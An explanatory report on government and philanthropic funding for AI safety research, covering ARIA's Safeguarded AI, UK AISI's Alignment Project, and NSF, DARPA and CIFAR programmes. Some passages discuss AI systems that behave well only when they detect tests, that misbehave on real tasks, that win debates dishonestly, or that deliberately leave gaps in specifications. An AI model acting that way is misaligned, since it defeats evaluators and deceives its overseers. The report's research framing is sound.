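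A real controller acts thousands of times on many lines, and one inequality can't cover that. Researchers can instead look for a function that gives every state of the grid a danger score of at least 0, and at least 1 in any overload. If the controller's actions never raise the score on average, the chance of ever reaching an overload is at most the starting score. A grid that starts at 0.01 therefore has at most a 1% chance of overload. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. Finding one is hard, but an AI system can do it, and the checker only has to confirm that the function meets the conditions.

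### What a successful demonstration was supposed to achieve

Dalrymple hoped that a working gatekeeper would make an international agreement on AI possible. In his simplified game, rival powers decide whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought most people expected this approach to take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI, and no player would want the deal on those terms. If a successful programme persuaded them that it would take 13 years and earn 6%, each player would have good reason to join as long as the others did. The figures were his assumptions, but the game explains why ARIA later treated the poor prospects for an agreement as a reason to change the programme.

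### Who received the money

ARIA planned to run the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, with £59 million divided among three areas. Dalrymple matched each one to an objection. The tooling area would answer people who thought nobody could specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning area would answer those who accepted that but doubted that a provably safe system could compete with an ordinary one. Applications would answer those who expected that nobody would adopt it. (ARIA renumbered these areas in 2026, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in older documents and applications in newer ones.)

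Most of the theory was in the tooling area, where ARIA lists 22 projects. Together, they were to define a language in which people and AI systems could write models, specifications and proofs. One safety model may need both the differential equations a grid engineer might use and the random processes an epidemiologist might use, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Dalrymple wanted a framework general enough to hold many kinds of model, including ones nobody had written yet, so that researchers wouldn't have to settle in advance which kinds of things the world contains.

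Nine of the 22 project titles name category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, or one of its standard tools. The researchers hope to use it to join models built in different styles. For example, Sam Staton at Oxford applied it to probability, and David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK applied it to systems that change over time. Other projects came from formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs to show that a system meets a written specification. One of these was Mirco Giacobbe's project on supermartingales at Birmingham. ARIA also funded specialists in programming languages and a project on complex systems led by Fernando Rosas at Sussex. Two of the 22 leaders, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, were independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy of ALTER led a project on her learning-theoretic agenda.

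ARIA's list doesn't include grant amounts, but the University of Oxford published the amounts for its three theory projects. Staton's project received £682,000, Alessandro Abate's work on certifying AI agents £234,000, and Nobuko Yoshida's work on distributed processes £85,000. Most grants to individuals from regrantors and small funds are nearer the bottom of this range or below it.

Tooling also included software infrastructure and interfaces for writing and checking specifications. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding call notice, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI: Technical Areas 1.2 + 1.3*, lists £14.2 million for three to six teams, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. Another six teams worked on social and legal questions. Markus Brill at Warwick studied how to combine people's preferences about safety, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI worked on AI systems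 that follow the law. Other teams covered public deliberation, the governance of AI developers and ways to verify a system without exposing private information.

Nine teams working on applications began by studying what particular industries needed, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

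For the programme's machine learning work, ARIA planned to spend £1 million on up to five small teams, which would each have three and a half months to prepare a full proposal. It would then give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single organisation.

### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

The winner was supposed to train AI systems to build models of the world, reason consistently from them, verify that plans were safe, and act as controllers whose safety others could prove. ARIA set the deadline for 1 October 2025 but stopped the selection close to that date. It explained why on 28 November in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple.

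Dalrymple said each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same. He now expected ordinary commercial models to supply many of the capabilities that ARIA had planned to pay for. When he told colleagues he would probably select no one, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", an option Dalrymple had not realised he had.

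There is some evidence for his forecast. ARIA later cited a test in which off-the-shelf language models, none of them built for Safeguarded AI, were given 12,504 specifications and had to write programs that met them, along with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies code written in Rust, and 27% in Lean.

But this evidence mainly concerns writing proofs, a skill that companies have their own reasons to improve. Training a grid controller so that its safety is easy to prove is a more specialised task, and Dalrymple offered no evidence that frontier companies would take it on. Since ARIA is meant to fund what others won't, there was a case for keeping a smaller award for this part.

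Dalrymple's expectation that he would choose nobody may partly reflect how few groups could meet the call's conditions. ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly, because it doubted that they would meet its standards of governance and security. The host had to be a UK non-profit, and applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They could write up to 40 pages on how they would organise and govern the new body, but only 10 on the technical questions. ARIA wanted these safeguards because the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

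### The turn to cybersecurity

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, which would have turned a few of the early studies into working products for industries such as energy and healthcare. The original plan assumed that companies might never make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could become the normal way to use it. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this assumption. The existing teams kept their funding until its scheduled end, and ARIA said it might extend it for a few.

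Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, became programme director. In her revised thesis of May 2026, she moved the £18 million to tooling. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which were supposed to control what powerful AI systems did, had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to the harms of advanced AI. Researchers would also protect computers and infrastructure from AI systems that no gatekeeper controlled.

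Cybersecurity suited that aim partly because AI systems were finding weaknesses in widely used software faster than people could repair them. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a public letter by Ammann, compared patching bugs with proving their absence. Patching helps, but attackers can use the same AI tools to find bugs, and each patch fixes only one. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. There was also a precedent in verified flight-control software, some of it for a crewed helicopter, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded between 2012 and 2017 and which expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, is now ARIA's chief executive.

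The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it takes. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, or about 340 lines per person-year. At that pace, a team of four working for 15 months (five person-years) could verify about 1,700 lines. ARIA is betting that AI can speed up the search for proofs enough to make verifying much larger programs practical.

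ARIA opened a £20 million call on this basis on 20 May 2026, with a first deadline of 1 July. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" at £2.5–3.5 million each to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its security. One independent "red team" would receive £2–3 million to attack that software. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one week of attack, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA said it would turn down projects that offered only tools or had no plausible route to real use. It also required teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

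ARIA has since announced eight projects worth £22 million, more than the original call offered. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA reopened the call for blue teams on 4 September. At the end of November, it will decide on proposals submitted by 31 October, and it expects to fund only a small number.

| Area | Original plan | After the change |
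|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | 15 active, 7 closed |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m for 3–6 teams | Continues; tooling as a whole gains £18m |
| Social and legal questions | 6 teams | Continues |
| Machine learning | £1m for up to 5 teams, then £18m for one | £18m award cancelled |
| Applications | 9 teams, then a second phase | Second phase cancelled; £22m for 8 cybersecurity projects |

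### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can model a hospital or an economy as fully as a single power line, because the modellers may not know what they have left out.

Dalrymple replied that a model needs to cover only what matters for one task, and that it can include ignorance. Ammann kept this idea. The theory teams are trying to handle ordinary probabilities together with "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. The cautious grid model does this in a small way by making no assumption about the shape of the errors. As the battery example shows, admitting more ignorance usually means a more expensive plan.

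Ammann also wants software to compare the model with what happens after deployment. Under the cautious grid model, demand should exceed the forecast by 20 MW no more than about once in 100 hours. If that happened three times in a day, engineers would have good reason to abandon the model. But they would learn this only after the errors had begun, so monitoring helps much less where the first failure would be a catastrophe. ARIA weakened the guarantee in another way in 2024, when it agreed to consider methods whose estimates are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computing power.

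Moving to cybersecurity made the modelling problem easier, because a program's behaviour is far better defined than a hospital's, but it didn't remove the problem. Processor manuals, for example, describe how a chip should behave in hundreds of pages of sometimes ambiguous prose, so researchers often lack an exact model of the hardware that runs a verified program. ARIA's claim that defenders can gain the advantage also covers only attacks made by sending data to a system, not those that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing, other trickery or compromised suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

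### Who writes the specification?

Mathematicians can calculate what a given limit on risk requires, but even with a perfect model, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the grid example, suppose the town's hospital wants the chance of overload to be at most 0.1% instead of 1%. Under the cautious model, the margin must rise from about 20 MW to about 63 MW, so the battery must supply about 58 MW instead of 15.

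ARIA funded the six social and legal teams partly for this reason. Ammann wants the people affected by a system to deliberate about its specification, and researchers to develop fair ways of combining their preferences when they disagree. This is a sensible division of labour, but it adds a political problem to a technical programme due to finish at the end of 2027.

Specifications for security software are less contentious, though they can still be incomplete. One of ARIA's example projects is a verified system for managing a private network, in which only authorised devices can find and reach one another. The proof would assume that the system for issuing identities works. If a thief obtained a genuine identity, the software could meet its specification and still let the thief in. To address this, ARIA has a red team look for attacks that the specification missed. The test of 12,504 specifications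 doesn't address this problem, since the models were given the specifications.

Ammann accepts that writing a good specification for a real system remains hard, and says most of the trust now rests on specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is paying for interfaces that would help people find the gaps. AI systems will also help write the specifications, and a proof checker can't detect a gap that an AI system left on purpose. Ammann's open questions include how reliable and well aligned these AI systems will be, and whether people will still be able to steer frontier models through 2030. The gatekeeper was meant to remove the need to trust powerful AI, but its users would still depend on people noticing when an AI assistant had written the wrong rules.

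### Did the change narrow the theory?

Dalrymple presented the change as a broadening, in which the tools would help with software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as the control of physical systems such as power grids. Their intended uses did broaden, but the theory behind them changed very little. Both versions of the thesis require a common language that can join many kinds of model and represent several kinds of uncertainty, and Ammann's version still relies on category theory.

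The programme has not brought in new kinds of theorist either. The theory call has closed, and Ammann reported in May 2026 that tooling was fully funded. ARIA left existing tooling contracts unchanged, but it now marks seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including Kosoy's, which had the clearest roots in earlier alignment theory. The closed label doesn't show whether a project ended early or finished. ARIA has not published how much of the extra £18 million went to theory and how much to infrastructure.

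The £22 million for cybersecurity went to program verification, which already had an established research community. The projects may well make the world safer, and the work on containing AI agents is directly relevant to AI control. But proving that a firewall works does not show what a powerful AI system is trying to do.

On balance, the change widened the uses of formal verification but narrowed the range of alignment theory that new applicants could get funding for. ARIA supports a broader mix of research indirectly through the Alignment Project, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists it among the backers. Safeguarded AI itself now has no open call for new alignment ideas, unless they can become production-grade security software by November 2027.

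## What did the UK-led Alignment Project ask for, and whom did it pay?

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. It published a long list of questions and invited researchers from any discipline or country to propose answers, whereas ARIA had built Safeguarded AI around one director's plan. UK AISI said grants would typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

### The coalition and its money

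The fund opened with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), nine partners joined UK AISI at the start. They included public bodies in Britain and Canada, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS promised up to £5 million in computing credits, and private funders offered venture capital to start-ups working on alignment.

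Six more partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, had joined by February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, the Alignment Project had grown from about $20 million to about $36 million. This was a lot for the field, given Transformer's estimate that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The comparison overstates the project's relative size, because some of its grants last two years and Open Philanthropy's figure covers one. Even so, researchers whose work didn't appeal to Open Philanthropy now had another large funder to approach.

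### OpenAI's contribution

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, through Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that administers the grant. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), OpenAI said that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but that outside teams should test other assumptions. It also said that progress might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so it wanted to fund some work that would be useful even if current methods, which its own products depend on, stopped working as systems grew.

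Company funding raises the worry that a company could steer research on the dangers of its own products. OpenAI's money makes up about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch. Companies' total share could be well above a fifth, because the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) gives OpenAI's amount but not Microsoft's or Anthropic's.

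OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection process and would pay for more of the projects that had passed it. The timing supports this, since UK AISI published its agenda in July 2025 and planned to draw up its shortlist that September, five months before OpenAI announced its contribution. But the fund's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI could have done so and still kept its promise, because this scoring was already part of the process. UK AISI could largely settle whether OpenAI influenced the selection by publishing which partner paid for which project.

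Company money could also influence what the fund asks for over time, because a fund that relies on voluntary contributions has a reason to keep its donors happy. There is little sign of this in the first round, which paid for some work that could embarrass AI companies, including a study of models that behave well only during tests. The risk would be greater in later rounds, when UK AISI would be writing an agenda with its largest corporate donors already involved.

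### What the agenda asked for

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to. The other is to design systems that don't try. The agenda divides the work into eleven areas, roughly ordered from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
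3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Methods for post-training and elicitation, which adjust a trained model or draw out what it can do
11. AI control

Applicants could also propose work outside the list if it served either goal. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the agenda as "surprisingly theoretical / broad". UK AISI acknowledged that some areas had much more detail than others, mostly because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those areas. It hoped to add detail on the others in later versions.

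Computational complexity theory is one of the areas closest to UK AISI's own interests. It can help researchers design debates between two AI systems that a person can judge correctly, even though both systems are far more capable than the person.

Suppose two AI systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and a judge has time to read only one of them. The judge asks each system for the total of the first half and the total of the second. Since the overall totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one of the halves. The judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process. After ten rounds the systems disagree about a single invoice, and the judge reads it. If one system has been honest throughout, it wins. A million invoices would take 20 rounds.

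Legal and scientific arguments may not split into smaller parts as neatly as sums do. A dishonest system could present 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false, and the honest system might be sure that there is an error but unable to find it. Complexity theorists don't yet know whether any set of rules would let the honest system win such a debate without far more computing power than the dishonest one.

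A different approach uses economic theory, including information design, which means choosing what someone gets to know before they act. For example, researchers could ask what developers should tell an AI system about which of its tasks are tests.

In an invented example, a system will handle 100 tasks, 10 of which are tests. By its own goals, it gains 1 point for misbehaving on a real task and loses 4 for misbehaving on a test, because the developers catch it. If the system is told only that one task in ten is a test, misbehaving every time would gain 90 points and lose 40, so it misbehaves. The developers could instead tell it, truthfully, that the 55 least dangerous tasks are real, and say nothing about the other 45, which are the 10 tests and the 35 most dangerous real tasks. Misbehaving on all 45 would gain 35 points and lose 40, so the system behaves on them. The developers get good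 behaviour on the most dangerous tasks without running any more tests, but the system misbehaves on the 55 tasks they identified as real.

The calculation assumes that the system weighs gains and losses consistently and can't tell on its own when it is being tested. Nobody knows how well the first assumption fits language models, and there is growing reason to doubt the second.

### How the selection worked

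UK AISI's *How to apply* and its longer guidance for applicants describe a process in four steps:

1. **Expression of interest.** Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit a short form. It allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant publications or other outputs.
2. **Shortlist.** UK AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver.
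3. **Four weeks with a research sponsor.** Each shortlisted team worked with an assigned expert to develop a full proposal and budget.
4. **Expert review.** Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The panel was independent of the sponsors who had helped to write them.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

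| Stage | Number | Success rate at this stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | More than 800 | | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | Under 13% | Under 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | Under 7.5% |

UK AISI therefore made most of its choices at the first step, based on about 1,200 words per application. Its timetable allowed one week to shortlist the expressions of interest. At half an hour each, 800 forms take 400 hours to read, or a full week's work for ten people. If UK AISI kept to the timetable, it either used many reviewers or had them read quickly. The short form saved applicants rejected at this step from writing full proposals, and those who went on to write one had a better than even chance of success.

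The 60 funded projects came from eight countries, while the applicants came from 42. The low success rate probably explains part of the difference, since fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded and many countries may have sent only a few.

The £27 million total is an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, though the cash average may be lower. If the total includes all £5 million of AWS's computing credits, for example, the cash average is about £367,000. Even that is more than half of what Oxford's largest theory project received from ARIA, and many times a typical grant from a regrantor.

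### Who could get through it

Few outside specialists know which questions matter for AI, a problem that had troubled private funders. Research sponsors helped with this. An economist, for example, could apply without knowing the alignment literature, because a sponsor could explain which version of a problem would be useful and which one researchers had already tried. UK AISI also offered continued contact with its alignment team during the project.

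Sponsors could also influence the proposals. Applicants who want funding will usually take a sponsor's advice, so there was a month in which 101 proposals could be steered towards what UK AISI and its experts already thought important. An independent panel guards against sponsors favouring their own teams, but it can't assess unusual ideas that applicants dropped during that month.

The rules suited established academics from other fields better than theorists without a university post. UK AISI invited independent teams on its website, but its application form required a university, registered non-profit or company to back each proposal. The criteria asked for a track record, clear objectives and tangible outputs. UK AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after the team had reported on its milestones. A salaried professor can manage this, but it is hard for someone living on the grant. Milestones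 are also hard to write for a project whose first task is to find the right definition.

UK AISI had good reasons for these rules, since it was spending public money and had to justify its choices. But the rules made it easier to bring new disciplines into alignment than to support theorists without academic credentials, such as John Wentworth.

### Ten of the projects

UK AISI highlighted three projects when it announced the awards, and the winners' institutions described others. The table sorts ten of these projects by country and by the agenda area closest to each project's announced research question, regardless of method. Some could fit two areas.

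| Lead | Subject | Country | Closest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Rules, incentives and information for governing AI | US | Economic and game theory |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Canada | Economic and game theory |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Estimating very rare failures | Canada | Probabilistic methods |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | How training produces misaligned systems | US | Learning theory |
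| John Duchi (Stanford) | Data needed to learn honest preferences | US | Learning theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | A more predictable training method | US | Learning theory |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Canada | Learning theory |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Whether corrective training can be trusted | Canada | Post-training |
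| LawZero | An AI system designed to have little agency | Canada | Post-training |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Models that detect tests | Germany | Benchmarks and evaluation |

Seven of the ten awards fall in the agenda's five most theoretical areas. The ten aren't a random sample, since UK AISI chose its three to show the range of the portfolio and universities publicise the awards they are proud of. Four of the ten are Canadian awards from a single announcement, and none is British. Still, the fund clearly paid for theory, including some by people with no obvious need to work on AI.

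A team can be counted as new to alignment if AI safety is not the stated purpose of its lead organisation or research group. By that rule, only LawZero and the ELLIS team were already in the field. The other eight projects came from people working in subjects such as economics, statistics and physics, or in AI more generally. This probably overcounts newcomers, because a professor can work on safety for years without running a group devoted to it.

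The Canadian research organisation CIFAR separately funded the four Canadian projects in the table that have university leads. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. That is well under half of the average implied by UK AISI's total. These four may be in addition to the 60, since UK AISI's website now refers to "over 60" projects.

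Bergemann and Morris are economists with long records in mechanism and information design, the fields behind the example of the 100 tasks. They and their colleagues will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", a developer's choice of what an AI system remembers. This has no close equivalent among people, because an employer can't make a worker forget. In the example, a system that remembered passing all ten tests would know that its remaining tasks were real, and would misbehave on them, so a developer might prefer a system that forgot. The project could produce useful rules for governing AI systems even if nobody learns how to give them good goals, but only if the systems respond predictably to incentives.

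Van Roy is studying where bad goals come from, whereas Bergemann and Morris can take a system's goals as given and ask how to manage it. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes his aim as a general mathematical model of how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. Experimenters can show that one training run produced a badly behaved model, but they can't easily show which features of the training were responsible or whether the same thing would happen in a much larger system. Researchers could use a general model to answer both questions if its assumptions match real training closely enough, a demanding condition that will take experiments to check.

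In his project, Duchi is working with Van Roy and his colleague Ramesh Johari to study what data an AI agent needs to reflect honest human preferences. Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people choose the more flattering answer whenever they can't check the facts, collecting more such choices only measures their taste for flattery more precisely. A statistician can try to work out which other kinds of data would distinguish what people like from what they would want if they knew more, and when no amount of data would be enough.

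Testing reveals little about rare failures, a problem that Dalrymple used to argue for proofs. Jiang plans to address it with statistical tools for rare events that AI evaluators seldom use. One standard tool, importance sampling, oversamples dangerous cases and then corrects for it. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind, and a model fails on 1% of those. Its overall failure rate is one in 10 million, so a tester who drew 10,000 prompts at random would almost certainly see no failures. A tester who drew 10,000 of the dangerous kind would see about 100 and could then calculate the overall rate. This gives much more information than ordinary testing and takes far less work than a proof, but it covers only the kinds of danger that the tester has thought of.

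Silverstein and Ganguli will test a theoretical approach to inductive bias on real networks. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed Energy Conserving Descent, a training method whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict which solution training will reach. The team will try the method at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions, which may be more complex, and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

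LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that a model can distinguish facts from opinions. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a third, which LawZero trains to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The second and third parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Researchers will need to test whether these messages reflect the system's actual reasoning.

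Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research focus. UK AISI had the expert reviewers and the moderation board assess the proposals, and there is no sign that the advisers chose the grants. But the overlap shows how hard it is to find eminent advisers with no connection to the applicants in a field this small. The fund would have been easier to trust if it had published its conflict-of-interest rules alongside the awards.

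The ELLIS project is much closer to the mainstream. ELLIS Institute (2026) says its grant will support five full-time researchers for two years to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is evaluating it. The team will develop ways to measure this ability and interfere with it, and will publish its data and code. The findings also matter to the theorists, because if models can reliably tell tests from real work, developers can't use the method in the economists' example. The system could identify which of the 45 unlabelled tasks were real.

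### The second round

In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI still expected this in March, according to its page on research priorities. By 13 August, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

UK AISI gave no reason for the change. According to its website, the first round awarded over £27 million, the whole announced fund, so another round on that scale would probably have needed new money. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist at the launch, has since left with colleagues to found Resolution. Neither fact establishes why the plan changed.

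The change matters most to people the first round had only begun to attract. The 41 shortlisted teams that didn't win a grant had spent a month improving their proposals with an expert, and they now have no second round to enter. Researchers in other disciplines who heard about alignment because of the awards can't yet apply to the fund that made them. Winners from fields such as economics or physics can return to their old subjects when their grants end, so whether they stay in alignment may depend on what other funders offer. The four Canadian grants come up for renewal first, in early 2027, and the ELLIS team's money lasts until early 2028.

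## What have other government grant schemes paid for?

The Alignment Project asked for theory and for new disciplines, and it funded both. Five other public schemes, two American, two British and one Canadian, also concerned the safety or reliability of AI. Where the recipients are publicly known, most of the money went to making systems robust, evaluating them or helping society cope with them, and little went to alignment theory.

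### Robots and power grids

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic research at American universities. In February 2023 it opened a programme on the safety of "learning-enabled" systems, those with a machine-learning component, such as self-driving cars. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to support the programme.

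NSF asked for theory, but only theory tied to a working system. Applicants had to define safety precisely, list their assumptions about the system's surroundings and back their claims with proof, experiment or both. The call mentioned at least one failure that alignment researchers study, in which a system competently achieves an objective nobody intended. But NSF said it would return, unreviewed, any proposal that lacked a learned component or a plan for validating the results. Snyder's proof about shutdown would not have qualified, because it concerns any competent agent and has no results that an experiment could validate.

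On 31 October 2023, NSF announced the first awards, which totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. Eight of the projects concern autonomous machines, power systems or reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results.

One of the eight, at the University of Pennsylvania, uses "conformal" methods, which calculate from past errors a limit that the next error will stay within, with a guaranteed minimum probability. In a made-up example, a robot judges its distance from obstacles with a camera, and engineers record its worst error in each of 99 trial runs. The 95th smallest of these errors is 40 cm. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, the chance of an error above 40 cm is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of errors. The robot can therefore stay an extra 40 cm away from obstacles.

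This is useful engineering, and applying it doesn't require understanding the neural network. But the guarantee holds only if the next run resembles the trials. An AI system that recognised trials and behaved better in them would break that assumption, and this is one of the main problems alignment theorists are trying to solve.

Two of the 11 projects were closer to alignment research. Researchers at Harvard proposed mathematically rigorous ways to stop generative AI, such as ChatGPT, straying from its intended behaviour in the near and long term. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to develop algorithms to verify and enforce constraints on what AI systems generate. NSF accepted a second round of applications until January 2024 and has since archived the programme. A four-year project from the first round could run until late 2027.

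### DARPA's theory of what models can do

Of the five schemes, DARPA's made the clearest request for theory. Its 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), sought mathematical guarantees about the capabilities of generative AI. DARPA expected experts in fields such as mathematics, statistics or theoretical computer science to lead the theory teams. Separate teams of computational, cognitive or behavioural scientists would test the theorists' results at scale on open models, and no organisation was allowed to do both the theory and the testing.

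DARPA set three levels of difficulty. At the first, theorists must use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others to within 5% of the actual value. At the second, they predict performance across whole classes of problem. At the third, they work out which model design will do best on a given class.

DARPA suggested Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a quantity can change, as one tool for the first level. Suppose a model scores 80% on one set of questions, and a theorist proves that its score can change by at most one percentage point for each unit of distance between sets. On a reworded set three units away, the score must lie between 77% and 83%, so a prediction of 80% meets the target. On a set ten units away, it could lie anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the same prediction could fail. The hard part is finding a measure of distance for which such a limit holds.

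AIQ is theoretical work, but most of it is not alignment theory, because DARPA wants to predict how well a system will perform and alignment theorists want to know what it will try to do. A researcher could predict a model's score on every chemistry test without knowing whether it would use that knowledge to harm people. The third level has the most in common with the Alignment Project's questions about inductive bias, since both try to predict from a system's design what training will produce.

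DARPA promised "multiple awards" in its call for proposals without giving a total budget, and its programme page doesn't list recipients. One recipient is the software company Kitware, which leads testing and evaluation and is building a toolkit called MAGNET for the purpose, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*. DARPA judged proposals first on scientific merit, then on their value to its defence mission and last on whether their costs were realistic. It warned applicants against offering low-risk ideas and junior staff to keep costs down.

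DARPA planned two 18-month phases and told applicants to budget for a January 2025 start, which would have ended the first phase in July 2026, though the actual start may have been later. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a 2026 talk about the programme, Patrick Shafto promised to take stock "after one year". He wrote that there was still essentially no way to guarantee, or even predict, how a model will perform once people use it.

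### Canada's turn to the social sciences

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million. It gave C$27 million to CIFAR, the research organisation that also funded four Canadian projects through the Alignment Project, to run an independent research programme. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the programme would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. This left less room for alignment theory from the start.

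*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists the first ten grants, each worth C$100,000 for one year. They covered subjects such as foreign disinformation, self-driving chemistry laboratories and AI coding assistants. One grant clearly brought other disciplines into alignment research. Its recipient, Gillian Hadfield, is using debate between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms, drawing on economics, political science and the study of cultural evolution. CIFAR then gave two larger teams C$700,000 each over two years, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025). One is building a tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence, and the other is reducing AI models' bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin.

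In October 2025, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years and required each project's lead to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities. Reviewers marked applications on potential impact on society (35%), originality and significance (25%), the applicants' record (15%), feasibility (15%) and the mix of disciplines (10%).

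CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but funded eight (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). In one, economists and a computer scientist will study how a community could steer a model's behaviour through techniques such as quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes uses *n*² credits. Suppose three people with 100 credits each decide whether a chatbot should give a certain kind of advice. Two are mildly in favour and spend 9 credits each, for three votes each. The third objects strongly and spends 64 credits, for eight votes. The objector wins by eight votes to six, but would have lost a simple majority vote. The project is theoretical work on what an AI system should be aligned with and doesn't address how to make a system follow the result.

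In another of the eight projects, Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, is studying "deceptive alignment", by which he means chatbots winning more trust from patients than they deserve by appearing empathetic. Alignment theorists use the same phrase for a system that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Both problems matter, but progress on the first won't necessarily help with the second.

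CIFAR had 24 projects by the end of March 2026. Its next call for larger teams, which closed on 21 April, sought prototypes, practices and tools, and excluded proposals aimed mainly at new knowledge within a field, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*.

### UK AISI's two smaller funds

Before the Alignment Project, UK AISI ran the Systemic AI Safety Grants, a scheme explicitly about society's resilience to AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put its budget at £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and UK AISI chose 20, each receiving up to £200,000.

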